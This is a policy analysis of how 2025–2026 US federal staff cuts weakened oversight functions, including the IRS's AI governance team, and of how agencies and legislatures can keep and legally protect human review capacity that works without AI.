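The staffing cuts and the leadership firings are separate pieces of evidence. Watchdog offices shrank about as much as their departments, as they would under a general drive to cut staff, even one with no hostility to oversight. The firings targeted oversight directly but removed very few people. Either could explain the drop in reports, since a new inspector general can decline to open an investigation even when the office has enough investigators.

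An AI-free review track faces both risks, since its reviewers might resign without being replaced or a political leader might dislike their findings. The first problem affected many more offices in the cuts of 2025 and 2026, including some whose work the administration had good reason to want done.

### The limits of an exemption

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, should have been among the agencies best protected from the cuts. The hiring freeze exempted national security positions, and in fiscal year 2023 Congress had removed a legal cap on the agency's staff so that it could grow. Its workload was the highest since the Cold War.

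Even so, the National Nuclear Security Administration's federal staff fell from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 about a year later, a loss of 11.9 percent. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, attributed the decline to very limited hiring and to departures that were mostly voluntary retirements or resignations. The agency also stopped the workforce planning it had begun in 2024, and so lost a way to notice which skills it was running out of.

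Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026) details GAO's findings. NNSA hired 35 people over four quarters, while 256 left. It carried out no reductions in force. The deferred resignation program excluded national security positions, yet 112 NNSA employees left through it. Staffing in mission-critical occupations fell by 13.6 percent, faster than in the agency as a whole.

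Officials told GAO that the cuts had led them to scale back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials. Newhouse (2026) also reported this in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. At one field office, the security oversight staff shrank by about 40 percent. These staff check the work of contractors, who employ about 70,000 people on the agency's behalf. With fewer staff to check that work, the agency relies more on what contractors report about themselves.

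NNSA's staff shrank even though its appropriation for salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million. An exemption lets an agency hire, but it does not require managers to do so, and it does not stop people from leaving.

The cuts worsened a staff shortage that the agency already had before 2025. Its attrition exceeded the federal average from 2013 to 2022, and one of its own studies had called for 2,369 full-time staff by fiscal year 2026, many more than it had at its peak.

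The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of former nuclear weapons sites. GAO found that 409 of its staff left in fiscal year 2025, 312 of them through deferred resignation. Almost half of those who left worked in mission-critical occupations. The office planned to hire about 174 people the following year, but 35 percent of its remaining staff will be eligible to retire by 2030.

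### Bank examiners and people who wait for a crisis

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, has perhaps the closest federal equivalent to a standby review track. Its Division of Resolutions and Receiverships handles bank failures. When few banks are failing, a budget officer could easily mistake such a division for spare capacity.

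The FDIC's staff fell by about 20 percent in 2025, from more than 6,300 to just over 5,000, through buyouts, early retirements and attrition. According to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026), the resolutions division lost 22 percent of its staff, and 28 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026. A second division, which prepares for the failure of large and complex banks, lost more than 20 percent. Its branch responsible for readiness had "significant losses".

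The crisis staff thus shrank at about the same rate as the rest of the agency, but losing the same share of people can do more harm there. If routine examiners fall behind, the agency can examine some banks later, but it cannot delay a bank failure until it has trained new people to handle it.

Supervision shrank partly because the administration wanted it to be lighter. The FDIC planned fewer targeted reviews and fewer examiners for banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, and it made consumer compliance examinations less frequent for some smaller banks. A government may reasonably decide that it has been examining banks too often, as Congress decided about grant audits. The losses among resolution staff are harder to defend on those grounds, because lighter supervision does not make a bank failure easier to manage.

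The inspector general said the full effect was still unknown. The banking industry was healthy, so the smaller workforce had not yet faced a serious test. The English audit system also looked healthy for several years after ministers abolished its public auditor.

### The IRS loses people who oversee its AI

At the IRS, the cuts reached the staff responsible for making sure AI worked properly. The agency had 126 AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, including tools for finding fraud and choosing which returns to audit. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 49 of the projects were in operation, including 18 that dealt with tax compliance and fraud.

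The team that governs the agency's AI told GAO that it had lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors who helped with oversight. The research unit lost 63 employees who supported AI, about a tenth of its staff. Most of the 63 had designed, built or overseen AI projects. The contracting office lost more than 40 percent of its staff, and about four-fifths of the AI projects depended on contractors to some degree.

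Under normal rules, some of these people might have returned or been replaced. The IRS had special authority to hire data scientists quickly but could not use it during the freeze. It had also dismissed AI experts because they were still in their probationary period. It later rehired some, but others had found work elsewhere. Officials expected the gaps to be hard to fill.

Meanwhile, in August 2025, Treasury's chief information officer told the department's technology staff to start integrating approved AI tools into their work immediately. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy AI systems without the staff needed to ensure they were used responsibly.

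The cuts reduced work on AI as well as staff numbers. A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff between January and May 2025, and the office paused or suspended its support for 10 of the team's 11 AI projects. An agency that shrinks first may struggle to fill the gap with AI, because it needs people to build, buy and check the AI.

Human review also produces training data for AI, a benefit that a budget office will miss if it counts only the errors reviewers catch. The IRS uses data from past audits to train the models that choose future ones. Officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency would complete fewer audits and might lack the data to train new models or update old ones, for example after a change in tax law. One official said that the IRS might stop using a model that ranks returns for audit because there might be nobody to carry out the audits.

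The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify its skills gaps and plan how to fill them. Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, wrote that the agency remained committed to meeting federal standards for AI. Its short-term hiring plans gave priority to customer support and audit staff, so it had not abandoned human review. But it did not yet have a plan to rebuild the expertise it needed to supervise its AI tools.

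### What officials say about people and AI

Officials disagree about whether people will keep checking what AI does. Robert Orifici of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the clearest assurance at a House hearing in July 2026. He said that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI tools only support that work, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

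Representative Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. About 600,000 claims were pending, 80 percent of them waiting for VA to gather evidence. AI may well help with that stage, because collecting and sorting records takes time examiners could spend on decisions. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Tom Barrett, also wanted a human to decide every claim, so the dispute was mainly about whether enough people remained to do so.

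Orifici and Budzinski can both be right. VA can require an employee to decide every claim however few employees it has, but with fewer employees, each has less time per file. VA's inspector general had reported in April that about 8,000 automated decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favor and summarized the evidence incompletely. These came from the pension and fiduciary service, not from disability compensation, so they don't contradict Orifici. But they illustrate a danger for any examiner who works from an automated summary, who has to open the original records to find out what is missing and is less likely to do so under a heavy workload.

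Other agencies have been more willing to present AI as a substitute for staff. NNSA officials told GAO that they would respond to staff losses by using technology and AI to work more efficiently, but said that a lack of expertise and restrictions on classified work limited what AI could do. OPM has proposed AI tools for offices with fewer staff.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore." The department had lost 17.7 percent of its staff by January 2026. Most of that loss occurred in the second half of 2025, when the department reported no reductions in force. Resignations and retirements were enough to convince Rojas that people could no longer supervise each step.

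Rojas was talking about computer security, not food benefits or farm loans, and he spoke for himself rather than announcing a policy. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. The agency's parent department, Homeland Security, had lost less than 1 percent of its staff. Two remarks cannot establish that staffing explains the difference, but a department that has kept its staff can more easily insist on human review.

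Will reported that Rojas also wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that he thought an agency should let them run without a person only if it had analyzed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored the tools continuously. Those are sensible safeguards against an agent reaching systems it should not touch, but they would not reveal that an agent with the right permissions had misread a claimant's payslips.

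## How much unaided review capacity to keep, and in what form

An agency that wants some staff who can read a payslip without AI has to decide how many to keep and how well they must do the work. Gan and Gan (2026) model this decision in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They treat human skill as a stock that shrinks unless the office replenishes it, and they reach an uncomfortable conclusion about what a sensible office does when its AI improves.

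### Why a better tool leaves weaker reviewers

In the model, an office looks for one specified kind of error. It has three sources of evidence: what anyone could notice without special training, what an AI checker adds when it is working, and what skilled reviewers add. The office loses part of its reviewers' skill each period, 15 percent in the main example. It can restore skill by having staff do some routine cases by hand, which reduces output, or by training them separately, which costs money. Either way, the added skill takes effect in the next period.

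Gan and Gan put the three sources on a common scale, so that they add up:

total evidence = baseline + skill + checker

If the office wrongly flags 5 percent of good cases, it catches a share of errors equal to Φ(√total evidence − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. When the baseline contributes 0.25, skill 0.48 and the checker 16, total evidence is 16.73 and the office catches 99.3 percent of errors. If the checker fails, total evidence drops to 0.73 and the office catches 21.5 percent.

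The office lets its skill fall so low because skill adds little while a good checker is running. If the office raises its skill from 1 to 2, it catches 14 more errors in every 100 with no checker, 9 more with a weak checker worth 2.25, and 0.2 more with the checker worth 16. The added skill costs the same in each case, but with a strong checker almost all of the benefit comes when the checker fails. An office that minimizes its expected cost therefore maintains less skill as its checker improves.

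Gan and Gan simulated three offices that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each office has used its checker for a long time before the checker fails.

| AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught with AI | Caught when AI first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
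| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These values come from a simulation with assumed costs, not from measurements of real offices. They are worrying because the simulated office loses skill even though it foresees the loss and bears all the harm from the errors it misses. With the intermediate checker, an office that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the AI first fails, compared with 50 percent for an office that bears all of it.

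None of this is a reason to buy a weaker checker. Over a long run with the checker down a fifth of the time, the office with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the office with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. The office with the best checker does worse only while the checker is down, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other office misses 23.0 percent.

The last column of the table is also too reassuring, because the simulated offices start rebuilding as soon as the checker fails and their training takes effect by the next period. A federal agency in 2025 would first have needed permission to hire.

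The result can fail where a tool makes expert judgment more valuable instead of replacing it. In the model, this happens only if the checker is weak and the office's limit on false alarms is below about 2.3 percent. Real tools may not follow the formula exactly.

### What a detection floor adds

A detection floor is the minimum share of specified errors that people must catch without AI. An office that aims instead to minimize expected cost has little reason to prepare for a failure it thinks unlikely, whereas a floor applies whenever the failure comes.

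Gan and Gan tested a floor of 50 percent. It adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because offices using them already keep enough skill to meet it. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period by 0.106, or about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still a third lower than the 1.203 for the intermediate checker, so an office that upgrades from that checker to the best one and then meets the floor loses only about a fifth of the saving.

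The 15 percent figure is unsuitable for a real budget estimate. In the simulation, the checker is down for a fifth of all periods, which would be a very poor record for a government system. If failures were rarer, the cost-minimizing office would keep even less skill, and the floor would probably add more than 15 percent. The floor is also low, since it requires catching only half of all errors. Raising it to 90 percent would take 3.4 times as much skill.

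This approach is more practical than the break-even calculation for twelve reviewers because it doesn't require knowing how likely a failure is. A legislature can set a minimum review capacity by deciding how much undetected error it will tolerate while the AI is down.

An office can also catch more errors during a failure by flagging more cases. If the office with the best checker raises its false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent, it catches 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5, with no extra skill. Among 100,000 claims of which 5,000 contain an error, it would catch about 1,450 more errors but delay 14,250 more good claims, or roughly ten for each extra error caught. For a benefits office, that trade-off is as bad as giving a second reviewer a veto. An agency that approves medical devices might reasonably accept it for a few weeks.

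### From a required level of skill to a number of posts

People have to meet the floor from the day the AI fails until new training takes effect. Suppose the office needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and starts training people when the AI fails. The training first counts four periods later. If the office starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, so it falls short almost at once. To have 1 left after three periods, it must start with

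1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

A promise to retrain people after a failure is therefore no substitute for the extra 37 percent.

Suppose a small review unit must catch half of all errors unaided, and let each period be a quarter of a year. Catching half takes a skill level of 2.46 on Gan and Gan's scale. On the day the AI fails, the unit needs 2.46 × 1.372 = 3.37, which is enough to catch about 60 percent of errors. If its reviewers score exactly 50 percent on an unaided test at the start of the failure, they will be down to 47 percent a quarter later. These figures assume that reviewers regain no skill from working by hand during the failure. They probably would regain some, so 60 percent is a cautious target.

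The number of reviewer posts needs a separate calculation because resignations leave cases undecided, whereas rusty reviewers miss more errors. An office can have both problems at once. If a tenth of claims are too urgent to wait, the office that decides 60,000 claims a year with 60 officers and an AI tool must be able to decide 6,000 without the tool. An officer decides 600 claims a year unaided, so this takes ten reviewers. The table shows how many unaided reviewers the office must start with so that ten remain until replacements are ready. It assumes that all reviewers are equally productive and that no replacements are already in training.

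| Reviewers who leave each quarter | Replacements ready after four quarters | Replacements ready after eight quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 11 | 12 |
| 5% | 12 | 15 |
| 10% | 14 | 21 |

The attrition rate in the middle row is slightly higher than the rate at which federal employees left in 2025. The eight-quarter column could describe an office that has to wait out a year-long hiring freeze and then spend a year training a reviewer. With 10 percent leaving each quarter, the freeze raises the number of reviewers the office needs beforehand from 14 to 21.

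Trainees already in training reduce the number of experienced reviewers an office needs to keep. If two trainees will qualify in the first quarter of the failure, the office with 10 percent departures needs 12 experienced reviewers at the start instead of 14. An agency that cancels its training course to save money should count the lost trainees as a cut to its reserve.

The extra reviewers matter only in a long failure. If the AI is back within the quarter, as Anthropic's models were in 2026, ten reviewers are enough. The reserve is mainly for an agency that has to give up a tool for good or finds that the tool has been wrong for a long time, so an office can't size its reserve from a supplier's average uptime. A tool that fails for a week every quarter has the same uptime as one that fails for a month every year, but the second leaves a month's backlog rather than a week's.

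### How good the evidence of fading skill is

The rates of skill loss in these calculations are assumptions. The best evidence on whether people lose skill when they work with AI comes from medicine, and it is conflicting.

In Poland, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, which found no other direct evidence of such a loss. The Hospitalist reported that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall was larger in centers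 that had started with higher detection rates.

This was a before-and-after comparison in one country, so a change in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall. The figures also can't provide the model's rate of loss, because they count colonoscopies in which a doctor found something, not the share of adenomas that doctors found.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but this could also be chance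 once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors had also gained more than a year of general experience by then, which could have hidden a loss. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies during the months when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once people stop using the tool. If so, officers who switch between aided and unaided cases every week are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and a team that never uses the tool is safer.

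Research on pilots, which Gan and Gan review, gives more reason to expect casework skills to fade. Airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and deciding a claim is almost entirely thinking. In a test of 126 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a difficult approach by hand. Long service is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could manage without the tool. But none of these studies involved caseworkers, and no one can yet say whether a benefits officer loses 10 percent of their skill in a quarter, a year or five years. An agency has to find out by testing the same people repeatedly.

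The model has other limits that matter for government. It assumes the office knows when its checker has failed, so the reserve doesn't help with a slow drift until somebody notices it. It also treats mistakes by people and AI as independent, which they seldom fully are. Gan and Gan leave out why people resign, though resignations caused most of the damage to federal review teams in 2025.

### Choosing which roles to protect

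Few agencies could afford a reserve for every task that AI takes over. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose a protocol for deciding which roles to keep. An analyst fills in a form about the role, a formula turns the answers into risk scores between 0 and 1, and the role then has to pass a series of tests.

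| Test | The role fails if | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves less than 15% | Keep the human role |
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | Risk is 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Risk is 0.70 or more | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Risk is 0.70 or more | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Risk is 0.70 or more | AI assists and a person decides |
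| Weighted average of the four risks | Average is 0.60 or more | AI does the work and a person supervises |

In the examples, the bank would automate invoice entry but keep people in charge of approving major software designs (0.80 for unwritten knowledge) and sorting urgent system failures (0.82 for resilience). Only the first three tests can lead to anything like unaided review. Under the others, a person works alongside AI and may lose the ability to work without it.

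The protocol's reliability depends on its weights, which the laboratory's own staff set by consensus, and the paper doesn't show which weights are right. The score for unwritten knowledge gives a weight of 0.4 to how hard the work is to write down, 0.3 to how hard the knowledge is to replace, and 0.3 to the damage from errors. Suppose a senior claims reviewer scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50 on these. The total is 0.695, so the role may go to AI. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 0.725 and the agency would keep the reviewer.

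Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that they have no validation results yet, haven't measured whether two analysts would fill in the form the same way, and calibrated the scores for banks, not public administration. They also warn that an institution could adjust the settings to justify cuts it had already chosen.

Two questions on the form would cause particular trouble in a review office. The resilience risk falls by 0.10 if the analyst answers that a manual backup exists, but no question covers whether anyone has used it. An office could therefore improve its score with the kind of fictional fallback Shelby described. The risk also falls by about 0.17 if people in the role detect new kinds of threat. That seems backwards, because it tips the protocol toward automating the jobs of the people most likely to notice cases that are new to the tool.

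An agency can still use the tests as a list of questions to answer in writing before it buys a tool, but it shouldn't treat the total as a measurement.

### Five ways to organize the capacity

*Redundancy in Disaster Response Systems* (Nowell, Bodkin and Bayoumi, 2017) studied the response to three large wildfires and identified four types of redundancy: backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking. Each type made the response more resilient in a different way but carried its own risks, which could undermine the response if unmanaged. All four have equivalents in casework. A standby team is a backup, and officers who can work with or without the tool are cross-functional. An office has duplication if a person and the tool both decide the same claim, and cross-checking if it compares their answers.

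The costs below are for the office with 60 officers and 60,000 claims, where an officer decides 1,000 claims a year with the tool and 600 without it. They exclude training and management.

A standby unit of fourteen reviewers who only train and wait takes up fourteen posts. If they decide live claims instead, they complete 8,400 a year. With the tool, 8.4 officers could do the same work, so the unit requires 5.6 more posts. The reviewers stay in practice and never come to depend on the tool. But they can handle only 14 percent of the office's claims, and they still have to rehearse taking over. In *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command*, a study of an emergency exercise at a university hospital, one participant said that when something that almost never fails does fail, "at first, nobody knows what to do," and that some hospitals deliberately shut down their systems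 for practice.

A standby unit is also the easiest form of review capacity to cut, because it has its own posts and budget line. It would have done badly under the tests that US agencies had to apply in 2025. But this visibility also makes the unit easier to defend, because a law can name it and an auditor can count its members.

The office could instead rotate unaided work among all its staff, using the hours required by US nuclear regulation as a starting point. To keep an active license, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Seven eight-hour shifts come to 56 hours, or about 11 percent of a full-time quarter. If all 60 officers spent that long on unaided claims, they would do the work of 6.5 full-time unaided reviewers, at a net cost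 of 2.6 posts.

Rotation gives many more officers practice at working unaided than a standby unit does, and for less money. If the tool failed and all 60 could manage without it, they could decide claims at 60 percent of the normal rate, compared with 14 percent for the standby unit. It is uncertain whether they could manage. Nobody has shown that 56 hours a quarter is enough for casework, the Polish results suggest that switching back and forth may do harm, and officers who learned the job on the tool would first need proper training without it. Unaided capacity also shrinks as AI improves and the work needs fewer officers. If a better tool let 30 officers do all the work, they could handle only 30 percent of it unaided.

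Deleting posts can't abolish a rotation of unaided review days, but a manager with a backlog can cancel those days without asking anyone. Aviation regulators had trouble checking whether a similar kind of unaided practice was happening. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency could not easily tell how often they did.

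A random share of live claims is the best source of cases for rotating officers. The tool can score the same claims, with its output hidden from the officer, to show the office where the two disagree. At 56 hours a quarter, the 60 officers would decide about 3,900 claims a year, or 6.5 percent of the total. If 5 percent of claims contain an error and the tool misses a tenth of these, the sample would contain about 19 errors that the tool had missed. That is enough to reveal a serious deterioration in the tool but not a slight one. A random sample also contains few rare or difficult cases, so officers would need to practice those separately.

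Like DWP's control group, the random cases are an easy target for budget cuts. But the best argument for keeping them is the yearly count they provide of errors that the tool missed and a person found.

Several agencies could share a pool of reviewers. If five agencies split the cost of fourteen standby posts equally, each pays for fewer than three. Suppose each agency has a 10 percent chance of a long AI failure in any year, and the failures are independent. Two or more agencies would have a failure in the same year only about 8 percent of the time, so one pool would usually be enough. But the failures would not be independent if all five agencies used the same supplier. When Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026, a pool whose members all relied on those models would have had to split its reviewers among every member at once.

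The pool's reviewers would also need to know five sets of rules and have access to five sets of files, which is more realistic for states that run the same federal benefit than for a tax office and a visa office. Each member would be tempted to cut its own contribution and rely on the others, much as the agencies in Ting's model leave the effort to one another.

A list of retirees and contractors to call on appears to be the cheapest option, because the agency pays little until it needs them. The retirees learned the work before the tool arrived, but skills fade in retirement too. On Gan and Gan's scale, a reviewer who retires able to catch 75 percent of errors and then loses 10 percent of their skill each quarter would catch about 47 percent after two years. The agency would have to pay for regular practice, and retirees would need to learn any rules that had changed. Contractors can stay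 in practice elsewhere, but they may well use AI for that work, so the contract has to require proof that they can review without it. Both groups are very vulnerable to cuts. In February 2025, the president ordered agencies to let rehired retirees and temporary staff go in areas that faced reductions in force.

The list of retired reviewers will also run out. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which AI takes over the routine work through which beginners become experts. Their argument is theoretical, but it implies that the people who retire in ten years will be a useful reserve only if the office has had them decide cases without AI in the meantime.

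| Form | Net cost in the example | Readiness | Everyday output | Exposure to cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby unit | 14 posts if idle, 5.6 if it decides live claims | High if it practices, but for few claims | None if idle, 8,400 claims if not | High, because its posts are easy to find |
| Rotation among all staff | 2.6 posts | Wide, but of uncertain quality | About 3,900 claims | Low for posts, high for practice time |
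| Random share of live claims | Nothing extra if rotating staff decide them | Good for ordinary cases, poor for rare ones | Decisions and a check on the tool | High if managers count only errors found per hour |
| Pool shared by five agencies | 2.8 posts each if idle | Good for one failure, poor for several at once | Little, unless members lend it cases | High, because each member can rely on the others |
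| Retirees and contractors | Retainers and refresher training | Falls quickly without practice | Almost none | Very high |

For this office, the best value is to have all staff take turns reviewing a random share of live claims without the tool. It should also add a few reviewers who never use the tool, because somebody has to teach newcomers to work without it and rotation may preserve less skill than the office hopes. With four such reviewers and everyone else rotating, the office would need about four extra posts, fewer than it would need for a standby unit of fourteen that decides live claims.

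Rotation is no longer enough once the tool becomes so productive that the office employs too few people to handle its urgent claims without AI. The office then has to pay for reviewers its daily work does not require.

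## Writing the protection into law

When an office pays for reviewers its daily work does not require, someone will eventually propose cutting them. A law can take that decision away from managers who have to find savings, but its effect depends heavily on the wording. Laws that create watchdogs usually name an official or an office and let the department decide the number of staff. Three oversight offices at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) show how small an office can become under such a law.

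### Three offices that the law required

The law that created DHS in 2002 also created an officer for civil rights and civil liberties, who reviews complaints of abuse by the department's employees, and an ombudsman for people who have trouble with immigration applications. In 2019 Congress added an ombudsman for immigration detention, whose duties include investigating misconduct and making unannounced inspections. Like an AI-free review track, these three offices cost money every year and slowed down other people's work, and much of their benefit came from preventing harm.

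On March 21, 2025, DHS sent reduction-in-force (RIF) notices to almost everyone in the three offices, a little over 300 people. In court it argued that the offices could meet their legal duties with "leaner staffs and more streamlined processes", according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025). But it told reporters that the offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*. Two weeks before sending the notices, it had asked OPM to approve a "100% RIF", arguing that the offices' functions "do not advance the national security mission of DHS", according to Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for three nonprofits that sued the department.

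The efficiency argument had some merit. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026) supports restoring the offices but describes DHS's oversight bodies as fragmented, with overlapping authorities. Even at full strength, the civil rights office left about 70 percent of the complaints it received uninvestigated. But a department that wants to remove duplication has to work out which posts are duplicates before it cuts them. By Public Citizen's account, DHS analyzed what the law required of the offices only after it had approval to abolish all their posts.

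Isacson and colleagues took the following figures mainly from a DHS official's sworn testimony.

| Office | Staff before the notices | Staff in December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and civil liberties | 147 | 30 | 80% |
| Immigration detention ombudsman | 118 | 5 | 96% |
| Citizenship and immigration services ombudsman | 40 | 2 | 95% |

The first row makes the civil rights office look better staffed than it was, because the 30 are contractors. Apart from its head and deputy, the office had two full-time employees, a fall of almost 99 percent.

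The 2002 law set no staff or budget for the civil rights officer. GAO found that Congress had assigned functions and officials to all three offices but set no minimum number of employees. It therefore concluded in July 2025 that DHS had not broken the Impoundment Control Act, which limits the president's power to withhold money Congress has approved. The offices' funding came from a lump sum of about $364 million for the secretary's wider office. Congress had suggested an amount for each only in an explanatory statement, which does not bind the department. GAO took no position on whether the cuts were otherwise legal.

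Another provision bars the secretary from using reorganization powers to abolish a unit established by statute. It seems to have had some effect. The layoff notices had announced the offices' "dissolution", but after a hearing in May 2025 the department posted notices that each office "continues to exist and will perform its statutorily required functions", according to Government Executive's *DHS says it won’t eliminate oversight offices but is still pursuing layoffs*. The layoffs still went ahead. DHS planned to rebuild the civil rights office with about 20 full-time employees and each ombudsman's office with five to seven, according to the timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. By December only the detention ombudsman's office had five people, two of them on loan.

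The detention ombudsman received 12,664 complaints in fiscal year 2023 and 280 in the nine months after the notices. DHS had closed every route for complaints except a web form in English. The form had brought in 282 complaints in 2023, so almost all of the drop came from the closed routes. The official in charge attributed the drop mainly to the loss of case workers who used to visit detention centers.

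### A year in court and a closure

The three nonprofits sued in April 2025. DHS (2025) argued that the nonprofits wanted to dictate the department's day-to-day operations in place of the executive. On May 23, Judge Ana Reyes declined to halt the layoffs but ordered DHS to post the notices about the offices' continued existence, according to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*. In July she denied a preliminary injunction as moot because DHS had by then announced that it would not abolish the offices. She refused to reconsider that decision on March 27, 2026, the latest ruling listed in Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*. A year after the notices, the nonprofits had not received the judgment they requested in January on whether the cuts were legal.

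In May 2026 DHS confirmed that it had shut the detention ombudsman's office altogether. "DHS did not shut down the Office of Immigration Detention Ombudsman—Congress did," it told NPR, whose report Michigan Public published as *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026). A new funding law had left out some immigration enforcement functions. The law did not order the closure and, NOTUS reported, did not mention the ombudsman. The 2019 provision that created the post is still in force. A lawyer for one of the nonprofits called the closure an "unlawful choice" in Romero and Pecorin (2026), *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down*. The wording of the two laws better supports his view, though no court had ruled on the question.

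### Six ways to word the protection

A legislature that wants more than a name on the statute book has several options. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Wording | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive guidance | Neglect, while the guidance lasts | Withdrawal at any time, without a vote | Almost none |
| A named officer | Abolition of the officer's job | Loss of everyone who works for the officer | Small |
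| A named office | Formal closure or merger | Shrinkage to one or two people | The agency needs a new law to reorganize the unit |
| A duty with outputs and deadlines | Complete inactivity | Token work that meets the count | Staff concentrate on what the law counts |
| A required capability or number of filled posts | Shortages from any cause, including resignation | Unqualified staff, or a test that is too easy | High, because the need may change before the law does |
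| A ban on spending money to cut posts | RIFs, immediately | Resignations and unfilled vacancies | High while it lasts |

The United States has lost one useful protection that rested on guidance. In a March 2024 memo, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to let people opt out of certain AI-enabled decisions and use a human alternative instead, where practicable. An agency that took this seriously would have needed staff who could decide cases without the tool. A new administration replaced the memo in April 2025, and the replacement has no opt-out. Guidance is still worth having, because an agency can try out a requirement and correct it before a legislature writes it into law.

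Naming an officer in law adds little if the officer has no staff to do the work. DHS maintained that its three officials would remain responsible for their legal duties after the layoffs, but in 2025 Ronald Sartini was both the citizenship ombudsman and deputy head of the other two offices. Naming an office worked somewhat better, since DHS had set out to abolish every post and ended up hiring a handful of people. An AI-free review track with so few staff might be able to keep its website running but not decide a useful share of cases.

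The DHS laws also imposed duties that were easier to satisfy on paper than in substance. Sartini testified that the detention ombudsman's small staff had carried out 22 inspections, which he took as proof that so few people could do the job. Opposing lawyers replied that the office had announced every visit in advance and sent one or two inspectors, without the medical and environmental experts who used to take part. Under a law that measured only the number of inspections, all 22 would have counted. The laws also required annual reports to Congress, which had been late for years and became later still. DHS argued that outsiders cannot ask a court to enforce this duty.

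A law that only required 6,000 decisions a year without AI would encourage the same response, because the agency could comply by picking the easiest 6,000 claims and having officers rush through them. The law has to specify how the agency chooses the cases and how many errors its officers must catch.

### A number of posts or a level of capability

If the 2019 law had required the detention ombudsman to keep 60 filled posts, DHS would have been in breach as soon as the layoffs took effect. A judge would have had to count employees, which is much easier than deciding whether five people can adequately inspect more than 200 detention facilities. A staffing floor also covers every way of losing staff, so an agency breaches it by not replacing people who resign as well as by dismissing them.

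But a staffing floor doesn't ensure that the jobs get filled. For several years Congress required the Border Patrol, also part of DHS, to keep at least 21,370 agents. By 2016 it had fewer than 20,000 because it couldn't recruit and vet new agents as fast as others left, even though the government wanted to enlarge it. A floor for reviewers whom the government would prefer to lose is likely to work less well, unless breaching it has some consequence.

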